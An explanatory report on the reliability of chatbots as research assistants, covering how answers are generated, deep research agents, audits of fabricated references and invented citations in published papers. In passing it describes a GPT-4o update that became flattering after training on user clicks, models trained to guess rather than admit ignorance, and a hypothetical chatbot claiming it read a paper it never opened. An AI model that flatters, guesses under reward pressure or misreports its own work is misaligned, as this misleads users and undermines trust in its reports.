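# Using general-purpose AI chatbots as research assistants: consistency, sourcing and the reliability of their self-descriptions

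## How a chatbot produces a research answer

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots, which are large language models given further training to answer users. A large language model, or model for short, is a program trained on text to predict the next piece of text. The same chatbot can draft a letter, look for studies on a subject, summarise a paper or write a report with references, and many people now use chatbots for these research tasks.

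Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that the most common purpose was searching for information, at 42% of all adults, though this includes questions about recipes as well as clinical trials. This use is at least as common among researchers. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) draws on 10,480 responses from 117 countries or economies. Nearly 50% of respondents reported frequent use of AI for "information gathering and editing", which combines two different tasks, and general-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools they mentioned.

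### From predicted text to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-word answer takes several hundred runs. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability is on "Paris", but after "The evidence on napping is", it is spread over "mixed", "limited", "strong" and other words, and the word picked influences the rest of the paragraph.

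Picking by chance according to these probabilities is called sampling, and it is the most obvious reason one question can get two different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the chips add up long columns of numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the text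 then differs from that point on.

After this first training, a model has learned to continue text, but not specifically to answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers next train the model on example answers written by people or by existing models. They then use preference training, which rewards the model for answers that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate higher. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI's signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

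The balance between these signals is easily upset. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. The model became so flattering that the company began to withdraw the update three days later, although tests before release had generally looked good. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Research answers are exposed to the same problem, because a rater can see at once whether an answer reads well but must look up its references to find out whether they are real. Similar pressures affect the length of answers and whether the model guesses or admits that it doesn't know.

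Before the user types anything, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer puts at the start of every conversation. Willison found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 asks for brief answers with brief caveats, and for a high-level summary unless the user requests depth. It also gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. A user who asks for the evidence on a question may therefore get an answer that lacks caveats because of an instruction they never saw. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's updates to the prompt do not apply to programs that call the model directly, so a test run that way may examine a model with different instructions from the one in the app. *System prompts* also reports that the published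 prompts do not include the versions used when Claude searches the web, which is when sourcing matters most.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes it as a scratchpad on which the model plans its approach, evaluates search results and chooses the next query. In the company's tests, the trace improved reasoning and instruction-following. The trace is predicted text, sampled like the rest of the output. It helps because the model then continues from text that already contains a plan and some intermediate results. Nothing in this process guarantees that the trace names the factors that produced the answer, so experiments are needed to test whether it does.

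### Answering from memory

When a chatbot answers the request "Summarise the evidence on whether afternoon naps improve memory, with sources" without searching, the model's input is the system prompt, the request and whatever it has written so far. This input contains no papers. What the model learned from papers in training is stored only as adjustments to a very large set of numbers, and it has no list of publications to consult.

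The chatbot therefore produces a reference the same way it produces any other sentence. After "as shown by", a surname is a likely continuation, followed by a year, words common in titles about sleep, and a journal that prints such papers. The software does not look the work up at any step. If a paper appeared often enough in the training text, the most probable continuation is the true reference. Otherwise, it is something that looks like a reference in that field, which may combine a real author with a title that nobody wrote. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) treats accurate recall and fabrication as two outcomes of one process, where the outcome depends on how often the work appears in the training data.

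*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, by having it recommend computer science papers. The bibliographic records it gave tended to be more accurate for papers with more citations, and beyond about 1,000 citations it reproduced the details almost word for word. The test made made-up references more likely than in ordinary use, since the model had to fill in a fixed format and could not reply that it did not know. The result is therefore better evidence for the link with citation counts than for how often users of today's chatbots meet a false reference. It does suggest that false references are more likely among rarely cited papers, such as those in small or new fields.

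A model generates both the claims and the references in its answer from what it learned in training, and either can be wrong when the other is right. It may correctly state that naps help people remember word lists but cite the wrong paper, or name a famous paper correctly but misstate its result. Work published after training ended is missing from what the model learned.

### Answering after one search

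A search-augmented chatbot runs a web search and uses the results as input when it writes its answer. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two basic tools. A search returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of a sentence or two. A fetch returns the text of one page. For the request about naps, the model has the system prompt, the question, perhaps ten snippets and the text of the pages it fetched, if any.

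Relying on search snippets instead of opening the sources is a common problem. Yu and colleagues ran two models on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding facts that are hard to locate online. Both models could search repeatedly and fetch pages, but a judging model classified GPT-5-mini as having relied on snippets instead of opening the sources in 20 of the 100 cases, and MiroThinker-30B, an open model, in 17. A snippet from an abstract may give a nap study's main result but omit that the effect had disappeared by the following week.

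A chatbot sometimes cannot open a page because the site blocks automated visitors. MiroThinker encountered such sites in 392 of its 4,666 steps on those questions. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran an automatic check on links that three chatbots had cited. Sites blocked the checker from between 6.6% and 17.0% of the links, depending on the chatbot, and most of the blocked links were to publishers' and scholarly sites. A chatbot that is blocked can still cite the paper based on its title and snippet.

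The ranking also introduces errors. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that retrieval systems commonly match texts by topic, regardless of whether the evidence supports or contradicts a claim. A search for "naps improve memory" brings up papers about naps and memory, including those that found no improvement. The model can tell them apart if it reads them carefully. If it doesn't, it can cite a real paper on the right topic that contradicts the claim it is meant to support. Search engines also rank some poor pages highly. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its research system consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce articles to rank well in searches, over academic papers that ranked lower. The company responded by adding instructions on source quality.

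When a chatbot uses search, the model still predicts each token from its training as well as from the retrieved text. The answer does not show which of the two a given sentence came from.

### A deep research run

A deep research agent is a chatbot mode that searches and reads in many steps before it writes a long report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reduces the designs now in use to one loop: plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesise. In the material Rao and colleagues examined, search-augmented models gave 3 to 24 web addresses per query, while OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 and Google's gave 113.

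Anthropic described its own system in June 2025, though the product may have changed since. Given the nap question, a lead agent, which is one running copy of the model, would split it into parts, such as naps and word lists or naps in older adults. It saves this plan outside the conversation because the system cuts off text beyond its 200,000-token context window, and the plan could be lost. It then starts several subagents, which are further copies of the model with their own context windows. Each subagent searches, opens pages and returns condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether to start more subagents, then writes the report. A separate citation agent uses the report and the documents to work out where the citations should go.

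No single copy of the model processes all the material. The lead agent works largely from its subagents' notes, so if a subagent leaves out a qualification, it is hard to recover later. The system adds citations after it writes the text. Anthropic presents this step as a way to make sure that every claim has a proper source. It may well help, but searching for a passage to support an existing statement can also turn up one that only nearly matches it. Rao and colleagues suggest that synthesis over many steps can also blend the patterns of several retrieved web addresses into a plausible one that leads nowhere, though this is a hypothesis because they could not inspect the companies' systems.

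Yu and colleagues counted what went wrong in 100 reports from each of two open deep research frameworks. One report could show several faults.

| Fault | Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the user's question or format | 51 | 7 |
| Filled gaps with material not in the retrieved sources | 25 | 80 |
| Passed over conflicting sources or leaned on a few | 10 | 23 |
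| None of these | 44 | 13 |

The table cannot show whether design or model caused the different errors, because the frameworks differ in both and GPT-5 judged all the reports, including those it had written itself. Still, it is hard to speak of a typical deep research error when 80 of one framework's reports contain material that their sources did not supply and the other framework more often strayed from the question.

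Some systems add a reviewing agent to catch such errors before the user sees them. Rasheed and colleagues doubt that it catches enough of them. The reviewer often works from the same notes as the writer, so it can confirm that the report matches the notes but miss errors in the notes themselves.

Random variation can also affect a research answer at more points than a short answer. A slightly different first query brings up different pages, which lead to different further queries. Anthropic reports that its agents vary between runs on identical prompts, and that one may search three sources while another searches ten.

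### Five questions to ask of an answer

With so many ways to go wrong, "is it reliable?" is too coarse a question. Anthropic itself graded its system on several scales, with separate scores for whether claims match the sources, whether the citations are the right ones and whether the answer covers what the user asked. For a reader who has only the finished answer, the useful questions are these:

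1. Does each source exist? A library catalogue or a working link usually settles it, although a dead link may belong to a page that was once there.
2. Does the source support the claim attached to it? Someone has to find the passage.
3. Is the summary accurate as a whole? Each sentence may have support while the answer omits the finding that matters most, so the check takes the full original.
4. Is the answer stable? One has to put the same question again, several times, in fresh conversations.
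5. Is the model's account of its own work true? What it reports having done can be set against the record of the session. Its stated reasons are harder to check and call for experiments.

A chatbot can cite a real source that does not support its claim. Suppose a trial of 60 students found that those who napped after learning a list of words recalled more of them that evening than those who did not, but that both groups did equally well a week later. A chatbot might cite this trial, with the right title and a working link, for the statement that naps strengthen long-term memory, even though the trial found no difference after a week.

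A chatbot summarizing a trial of naps and memory might write that the nappers recalled more words the same evening. The trial supports that sentence, but without the less favorable result from a week later, readers will think better of naps than the evidence allows. A summary with both results would be accurate. If the user asks the same question the next morning, the search may turn up a different trial, and the answer may end in "promising" instead of the previous day's "weak". If the user then asks whether the chatbot read the trial, it might say it went through the full paper even though the session record shows one search and no opened pages.

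## An audit of references that ten models wrote from memory

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. Walters and Wilder were among the first to count them, in 2023. They had two early OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short literature reviews on 42 topics, and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. In 2025, Linardon and colleagues found that the rate also depends on how familiar the subject is. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on less well-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

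*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reviews both studies and adds a much larger audit of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral, none of which could search the web. Naser asked each model for papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. Naser's "seminal" prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on the topic, and the "recent" prompt asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Each model answered every prompt three times.

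The instructions required the models to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident exist. A model that can correctly cite only five papers on fatigue in welded steel connections cannot meet both requirements, so the eight-paper minimum may have caused some of the fabrication.

### Matching references to databases

The responses contained 69,557 references. Naser's software looked each one up in three databases of scholarly works, Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A score of 80 or more is a "confirmed" match, 65 to 79 is "probable", and anything lower counts as fabricated.

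Suppose a real title has eight different words and the model replaces one of them. The two titles then share seven of the nine different words they contain between them, which earns 47 points, and the right authors and year bring the total to 87. If the year is also wrong and earns no points, the total drops to 67 and the reference counts as only a probable match, even though a reader who typed it into a search engine would probably find the paper at once.

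This matters because Naser's headline rates count probable matches as fabricated. The table shows the effect of that choice.

| Model | References | Fabricated, if a real one must score 80 | Fabricated, if a real one must score 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
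| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, the fabrication rate is 41.7% under the stricter rule and 17.4% under the looser one. Naser's validation supports the looser rule. He had GPT-4.1-mini, with web search, look up 75 references from each of the three groups. All 75 confirmed matches were real, as were 71 of the 75 probable matches and 8 of the 75 references that scored below 65. If those shares hold for the whole collection, about 17% of the references were fabricated. This estimate is rough because the samples are small and a language model did the checking.

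Naser calls the headline rates "conservative" in one place and "upper bounds" in another. They are upper bounds, since both kinds of error in the validation make fabrication look more common than it was.

The scoring can also be too generous. A correct title and year already earn 80 points, so a reference with invented authors can pass as confirmed. Whether such a reference counts as fabricated depends partly on the definition, which varies between researchers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports published fabrication rates from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and the prompt, and lists differing definitions among the reasons that studies are hard to compare. In Naser's audit, only 6.0% of the references that failed the stricter rule had no detectable resemblance to any work in the databases. Most were garbled versions of real papers. These take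 a careful reader some time to sort out, but a wholly invented reference may leave a claim with no source.

### Rates that do not fit together

The models did worse on recent work. Naser reports that 74.1% of references were fabricated under the "recent" framing and 55.0% under the "seminal" one. The gap ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Fabrication rates also varied by field: 26.6% in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes both patterns to how often a work appears in the training text. Older, famous papers appear in many documents, and AI researchers put much of their work online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This is consistent with Linardon and colleagues' findings on unfamiliar disorders.

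However, the framing rates cannot describe the same references as the table, because an average must lie between its parts and the overall rate of 41.7% is below both 74.1% and 55.0%. Naser does not explain the difference, but it may come from a further set of prompts, in which the models had to pick the five most relevant papers from a list of candidates. Papers copied from such a list presumably exist, so including them would lower the fabrication rate.

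The numbers of responses fit this explanation. Each model gave 1,515 responses, or five sets of 303. If two sets were the two framings and one was prompts that asked for no references, the other two sets, or 606 responses, would be picks from a list. The table would then mix references from memory with references copied from the prompt, while the framing rates would cover only references from memory. Naser's statistical test is also consistent with it. With rates of 74.1% and 55.0%, the test result (χ² = 917.6) fits a sample of about 23,000 references, a third of the total, if the two groups were similar in size.

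If this is right, the per-model rates understate how often the models failed to produce a confirmed match from memory, and the ranking may be unreliable. At five picks per response, the lists alone could account for up to 3,030 references per model. Most of the models gave between 6,800 and 9,000 references in total, but GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 and GPT-5-nano 3,293, so much of what these two cited may have been copied from the lists. Naser explains their low rates differently, suggesting that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when confident. Both explanations could be true, and separate counts for each type of prompt would show how much each contributes.

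### Newer models and the control prompts

Newer models did not always do better. Under the stricter rule, OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the looser rule, OpenAI's rate fell by 7 points instead of 34, and Anthropic's rose by fewer than 4 instead of 8. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have changed its training data or safety training, or may not have tested references, but has no evidence to choose between these explanations.

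When the prompts told the models not to cite papers or authors, the models explained each topic in their own words, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that requests for references cause fabrication and that models have no inherent tendency towards it. The test cannot show this, because the result shows only that the ten models can follow an instruction not to cite. A fair control would ask about the topic without mentioning references, as many users do.

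Naser also excluded the largest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and models that specialise in reasoning, and says that the results describe small and mid-tier models. He could compare sizes within a generation in two families, Llama 4 and GPT-5, and in both the larger model had the lower rate.

### Filtering by agreement

Naser proposes two ways to sort real references from fabricated ones without a database. Both rely on the fact that a model tends to repeat real references and to make up different fake ones each time.

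The first filter counts how many models gave the same title. Titles given by only one model matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles given by two models and 95.6% for those given by three or more. The second filter needs only one model, which answers the same prompt three times. References that appeared in just one of the three answers were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two.

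These figures may overstate how well the filters work. If Naser included the picks from supplied lists, models would often have agreed on a real paper because they had all just been given its title. Models from the same family also tend to agree because they share training data. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, while most pairs of models had between 15% and 25%. Agreement between models from the same family is therefore weaker evidence that a reference is real than agreement between models from different companies.

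The filters also discard real works. If a user asks one model three times and gets 40 references that appear only once, about 11 of them should be real, and the repetition filter removes them all. Those 11 are likely to include the obscure papers, because several models or runs will name the highly cited ones, which models recall much more accurately, as the test of GPT-4.1 in the previous section showed. Even before filtering, the confirmed references from Naser's models had median citation counts from 359 to more than 1,100, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. Filtering therefore does little harm when a user wants the standard works on a topic, but it may remove a small contrary study that the user is looking for.

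For a single reference, searching for the title is easier than running three models. The filters make more sense for long lists, and for these Naser also offers a program that classifies a reference by its text alone. It uses signs such as the number of authors, since fabricated references tend to have fewer and rarely include "et al." (5%, against 22% of real ones). Given one real and one fabricated reference from a model that was not in its training data, the program would rank the real one as more likely to be real about 83% of the time, which is good enough for deciding what to check first.

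A more thorough remedy is to have software write the references instead of the model. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as an author's surname with a topic and a year, and repeated the experiment three times. With ordinary web search, the model produced a fully correct entry for 28.2% of them. This rose to 47.1% when the model could search DBLP, a database of computer science papers, but wrote out the entries itself, and to 82.7% when software copied the entries from the database into a file. In almost all the remaining failures, the model had chosen the wrong paper, usually because the description fitted several. Direct copying guarantees that the reference is real and complete, but someone still has to check that it is the right one.

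### Why a guess pays

A model could output "I don't know" when it can't produce a correct reference. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers train and test models in ways that teach them to guess instead. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their argument has two stages, one for each stage of training.

The first concerns training on text. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training data and half of random errors, where the task is to tell which is which. A language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that a model that does badly on the test must also write errors of its own:

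error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data at that threshold. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. Training a model to predict text also tends to make δ small. A model that cannot tell the right birthday from the wrong ones will therefore write wrong ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

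The theory gives a rough minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. References are similar, because knowing that a study is about naps doesn't let one work out its authors or exact title. Kalai and Vempala's earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives references to non-existent articles as its first example of the problem.

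This minimum applies only to a model straight after its initial training on text. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" but often fails to, and the second stage of the argument explains why. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose the models with the best scores will tend to choose models that guess.

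Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. They set L = t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers, so the average is above zero only when p is greater than t.

Take t = 0.75, which gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 50% sure of a reference can expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point if it answers and 0 if it declines, so it should decline. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip; the later version has 3.)

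That later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* and tested the argument on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers tried a simple safeguard, much like Naser's repetition filter, in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and graded by it, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried.

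The same experiment showed how overconfident the models were. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that a model was right on fewer than three in four of the questions it chose to answer.

### How often models decline

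Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer models than Naser did, with releases up to May 2026, in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. The task was harder than most because in 50 of the passages the removed reference was itself fabricated.

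Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 14.9%, both saying they could not supply reliable bibliographic details. The other 24 models each declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses, but got every detail right in only 48.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on that measure, at 54.6%. The most common mistake was in the author list, where models tended to give the correct first author and invent the others, an error that a reader who checks only the title would miss.

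Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references least often, in 10.2% of all responses. But it answered less than half the time, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered, and fabricated references in 13.0% of responses. Per 100 prompts, Opus 4.8 named about 38 real papers and Sonnet 4.5 at least 84. If any real paper counts as right, the penalty rule with a penalty of 3 gives Opus 4.8 about 7 points and Sonnet 4.5 at least 45. Opus 4.8 scores higher only if the penalty is more than about 16 points, which would suit a user who wants to be at least 94% sure of an answer. The comparison is rough, since the models did not all receive the same passages equally often. Still, it suggests that frequent refusals are not enough unless they fall on the questions the model would otherwise get wrong.

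These results complicate the argument that public tests lead models to guess. Developers compete on much the same tests, yet one Anthropic model declined half the prompts while another hardly declined any. Public scoring alone therefore cannot determine how a model behaves, and developers have room to choose. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the theory, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, though most encourage guessing.

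Other causes probably contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes grading as amplifying errors that gaps in data and other limits would produce anyway. It also points to preference training, which can reward a confident answer whether or not it is correct. This seems plausible for references, which a rater cannot judge without looking them up. The overconfidence that Kalai and colleagues measured also fits this view. The models were told the penalty and still guessed too often, so they may estimate poorly how likely their answers are to be correct. Kalai and colleagues could reply that these models were trained under the old scoring and that one line in a prompt cannot undo that training.

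Training experiments offer some support for that reply. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So incentives can change how often a model guesses, at least on test questions with one correct answer.

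References are less clear-cut, since a model can name the right paper with the wrong co-authors, which doesn't fit a scheme with only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know". The right penalty also depends on the user. Someone collecting leads to check in a library catalogue may prefer eight guesses, three of them real papers, to a refusal, while a refusal would be better for someone pasting references into a manuscript. Web search gives a model more information, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

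## Invented references in published papers and consultancy reports

Maxim Topaz, who led the test of 26 models described above, once had a chatbot polish a commentary he was writing for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked them all. The journal's editor still questioned one, and Topaz found that the chatbot had added a reference to a paper that did not exist. He told the story in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, and said it made him want to find out how many such references get published.

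Invented references are easy to miss because they look right. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine one that a model wrote in a 2025 experiment. It lists three psychologists who have published together, a title that resembles those of their real papers, and a real journal with a volume number that fits the year. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give each article, begins like others from that journal but does not link to anything.

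### Three audits of the literature

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published their audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with an identifier, software retrieved the matching record and compared its title with the one the paper gave. If the titles differed, filters removed harmless cases such as shortened titles, and the software searched four databases for the cited title. If it found the title, the reference was real but had the wrong identifier. If it found nothing, it classed the reference as fabricated. About 91% of the references the software classed as fabricated were correctly classified.

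Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for references by title rather than by identifier. They used a sample of PubMed Central and three preprint repositories, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where authors post papers before peer review. Many real references fail to match because a database lacks the work or the software misreads the title, so the researchers measured how often this happened before chatbots and counted only the increase. For example, if 50 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2022 and 77 had none in 2025, the estimate would be 27 fabricated references per 10,000, although nobody could say which of the 77 they were.

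Topaz and colleagues extended their method to other sciences in an October 2026 paper for *PNAS*. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), a reprint of Columbia University's press release, reports that they checked references with a DOI in chemistry, physics, materials science, engineering and computer science. Two experts reviewed 400 of the references the software had flagged and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated.

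| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues | *PNAS* audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 500,000 |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2020 to 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| References checked | 97.1 million | 111 million | 21.6 million |
| Fabricated references | 4,046 found | 146,932 estimated for 2025 alone | 1,135 found |
| Share of papers with at least one | 1 in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 277 in early 2026 | Rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the repository | 1 in 1,600 in 2023, 1 in 435 in early 2026 |

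### Why the counts differ

The audits' results differ even for the same archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in PubMed Central contained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in just over three years. For the second half of 2025, the *Lancet* figures give a rate of about 1 fabricated reference per 10,000, while Zhao and colleagues' figures give about 27 per 10,000.

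Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit left out the 23% of references without an identifier. (According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), a reference needed a PubMed number to be included. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say that a DOI was also enough.) A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference entered the audit only if it carried the identifier of some other work. If slightly more than 1% of the references left out were fabricated, they would account for the whole difference. A rate that high is quite possible, since Zhao and colleagues estimate 1.91% for all references on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science, law and the humanities.

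A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) searched for references that listed both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors and reported more than 300 suspicious articles, an indication of what such an audit can miss. One of the articles, in a materials science journal, had at least nine apparently invented references with DOIs that led nowhere.

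The *PNAS* audit likewise could not check references without a DOI. This may also distort its comparison of fields, because computer scientists often cite preprints and conference papers that have none. The audit found 25.6 affected papers per 10,000 in physics and 11.1 in computer science, whereas Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in computer science.

The methods also make different errors. Topaz and colleagues filtered out doubtful cases and measured how many of the references they flagged were fabricated but, as Practical Neurology notes, not how many fabricated references they missed. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high if authors have started to cite more real works that the databases do not cover. It could also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and authors sometimes copy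 invented references from one another.

A hand check by Naddaf and Quill suggests that the higher estimates are closer to the truth. They worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, then examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. This is about 1 in 62 of the publications screened, compared with 1 in 458 in the *Lancet* audit for the same year. The true share may be higher, because Grounded AI had flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand. The sample covered all subjects and included books, so it does not directly test the *Lancet* figure, but it suggests treating that figure as a minimum.

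### How much of this is due to chatbots

None of the audits can show that a chatbot wrote a particular reference. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers, also invent references, and careless authors can garble a real one so badly that it matches no database record. The *Lancet* audit found 11 papers from 2025 with the same two core authors, all in one surgical journal. Together they contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues consider this pattern typical of a paper mill. But paper mills can use chatbots too, so the pattern does not rule out a chatbot as the source.

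The timing suggests a link between chatbots and fabricated references. Chatbots spread from late 2022, and biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Topaz and colleagues therefore expected papers written with AI to appear in the archive from mid-2024, which is when the rate of fabricated references began to climb steeply. However, their data start in January 2023, so they have no long record from before chatbots for comparison.

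Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references without a match stayed fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022 and then rose in all four collections. Subtracting the earlier level as a baseline removes human error and fraud if these stayed constant, but it cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of paper mills that grew over the same years.

They also looked for signs of AI use in the wording of arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more of these signs had more fabricated references (correlation 0.441), so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same tendency. Authors who cited non-existent work had published less before 2023 than comparable authors (62.1% less on arXiv). This would fit newcomers who rely on a chatbot and do not know the literature well enough to notice an invented title, but it would also fit people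 who bought a paper.

These results make chatbots the most likely main cause of the rise, though the audits cannot say what share of it they explain.

### Two documents with invented references

Some authors have explained what happened. *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain on 6 July 2026, just over nine months after publishing it. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, the journal's editors had noticed references they could not verify. The commentary's two authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, a list of PubMed numbers to turn into formatted references, which they did not check before submitting. Most of the dozen or so references were untraceable. An AI-generated figure also broke the journal's rules.

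If this account is right, the authors started with identifiers of real papers and ended up citing papers that do not exist. Software that copied the details from PubMed, as in Szeider's experiment, would have avoided this. The case also shows that an author who gives an invented reference may still have had a real source, though readers cannot tell.

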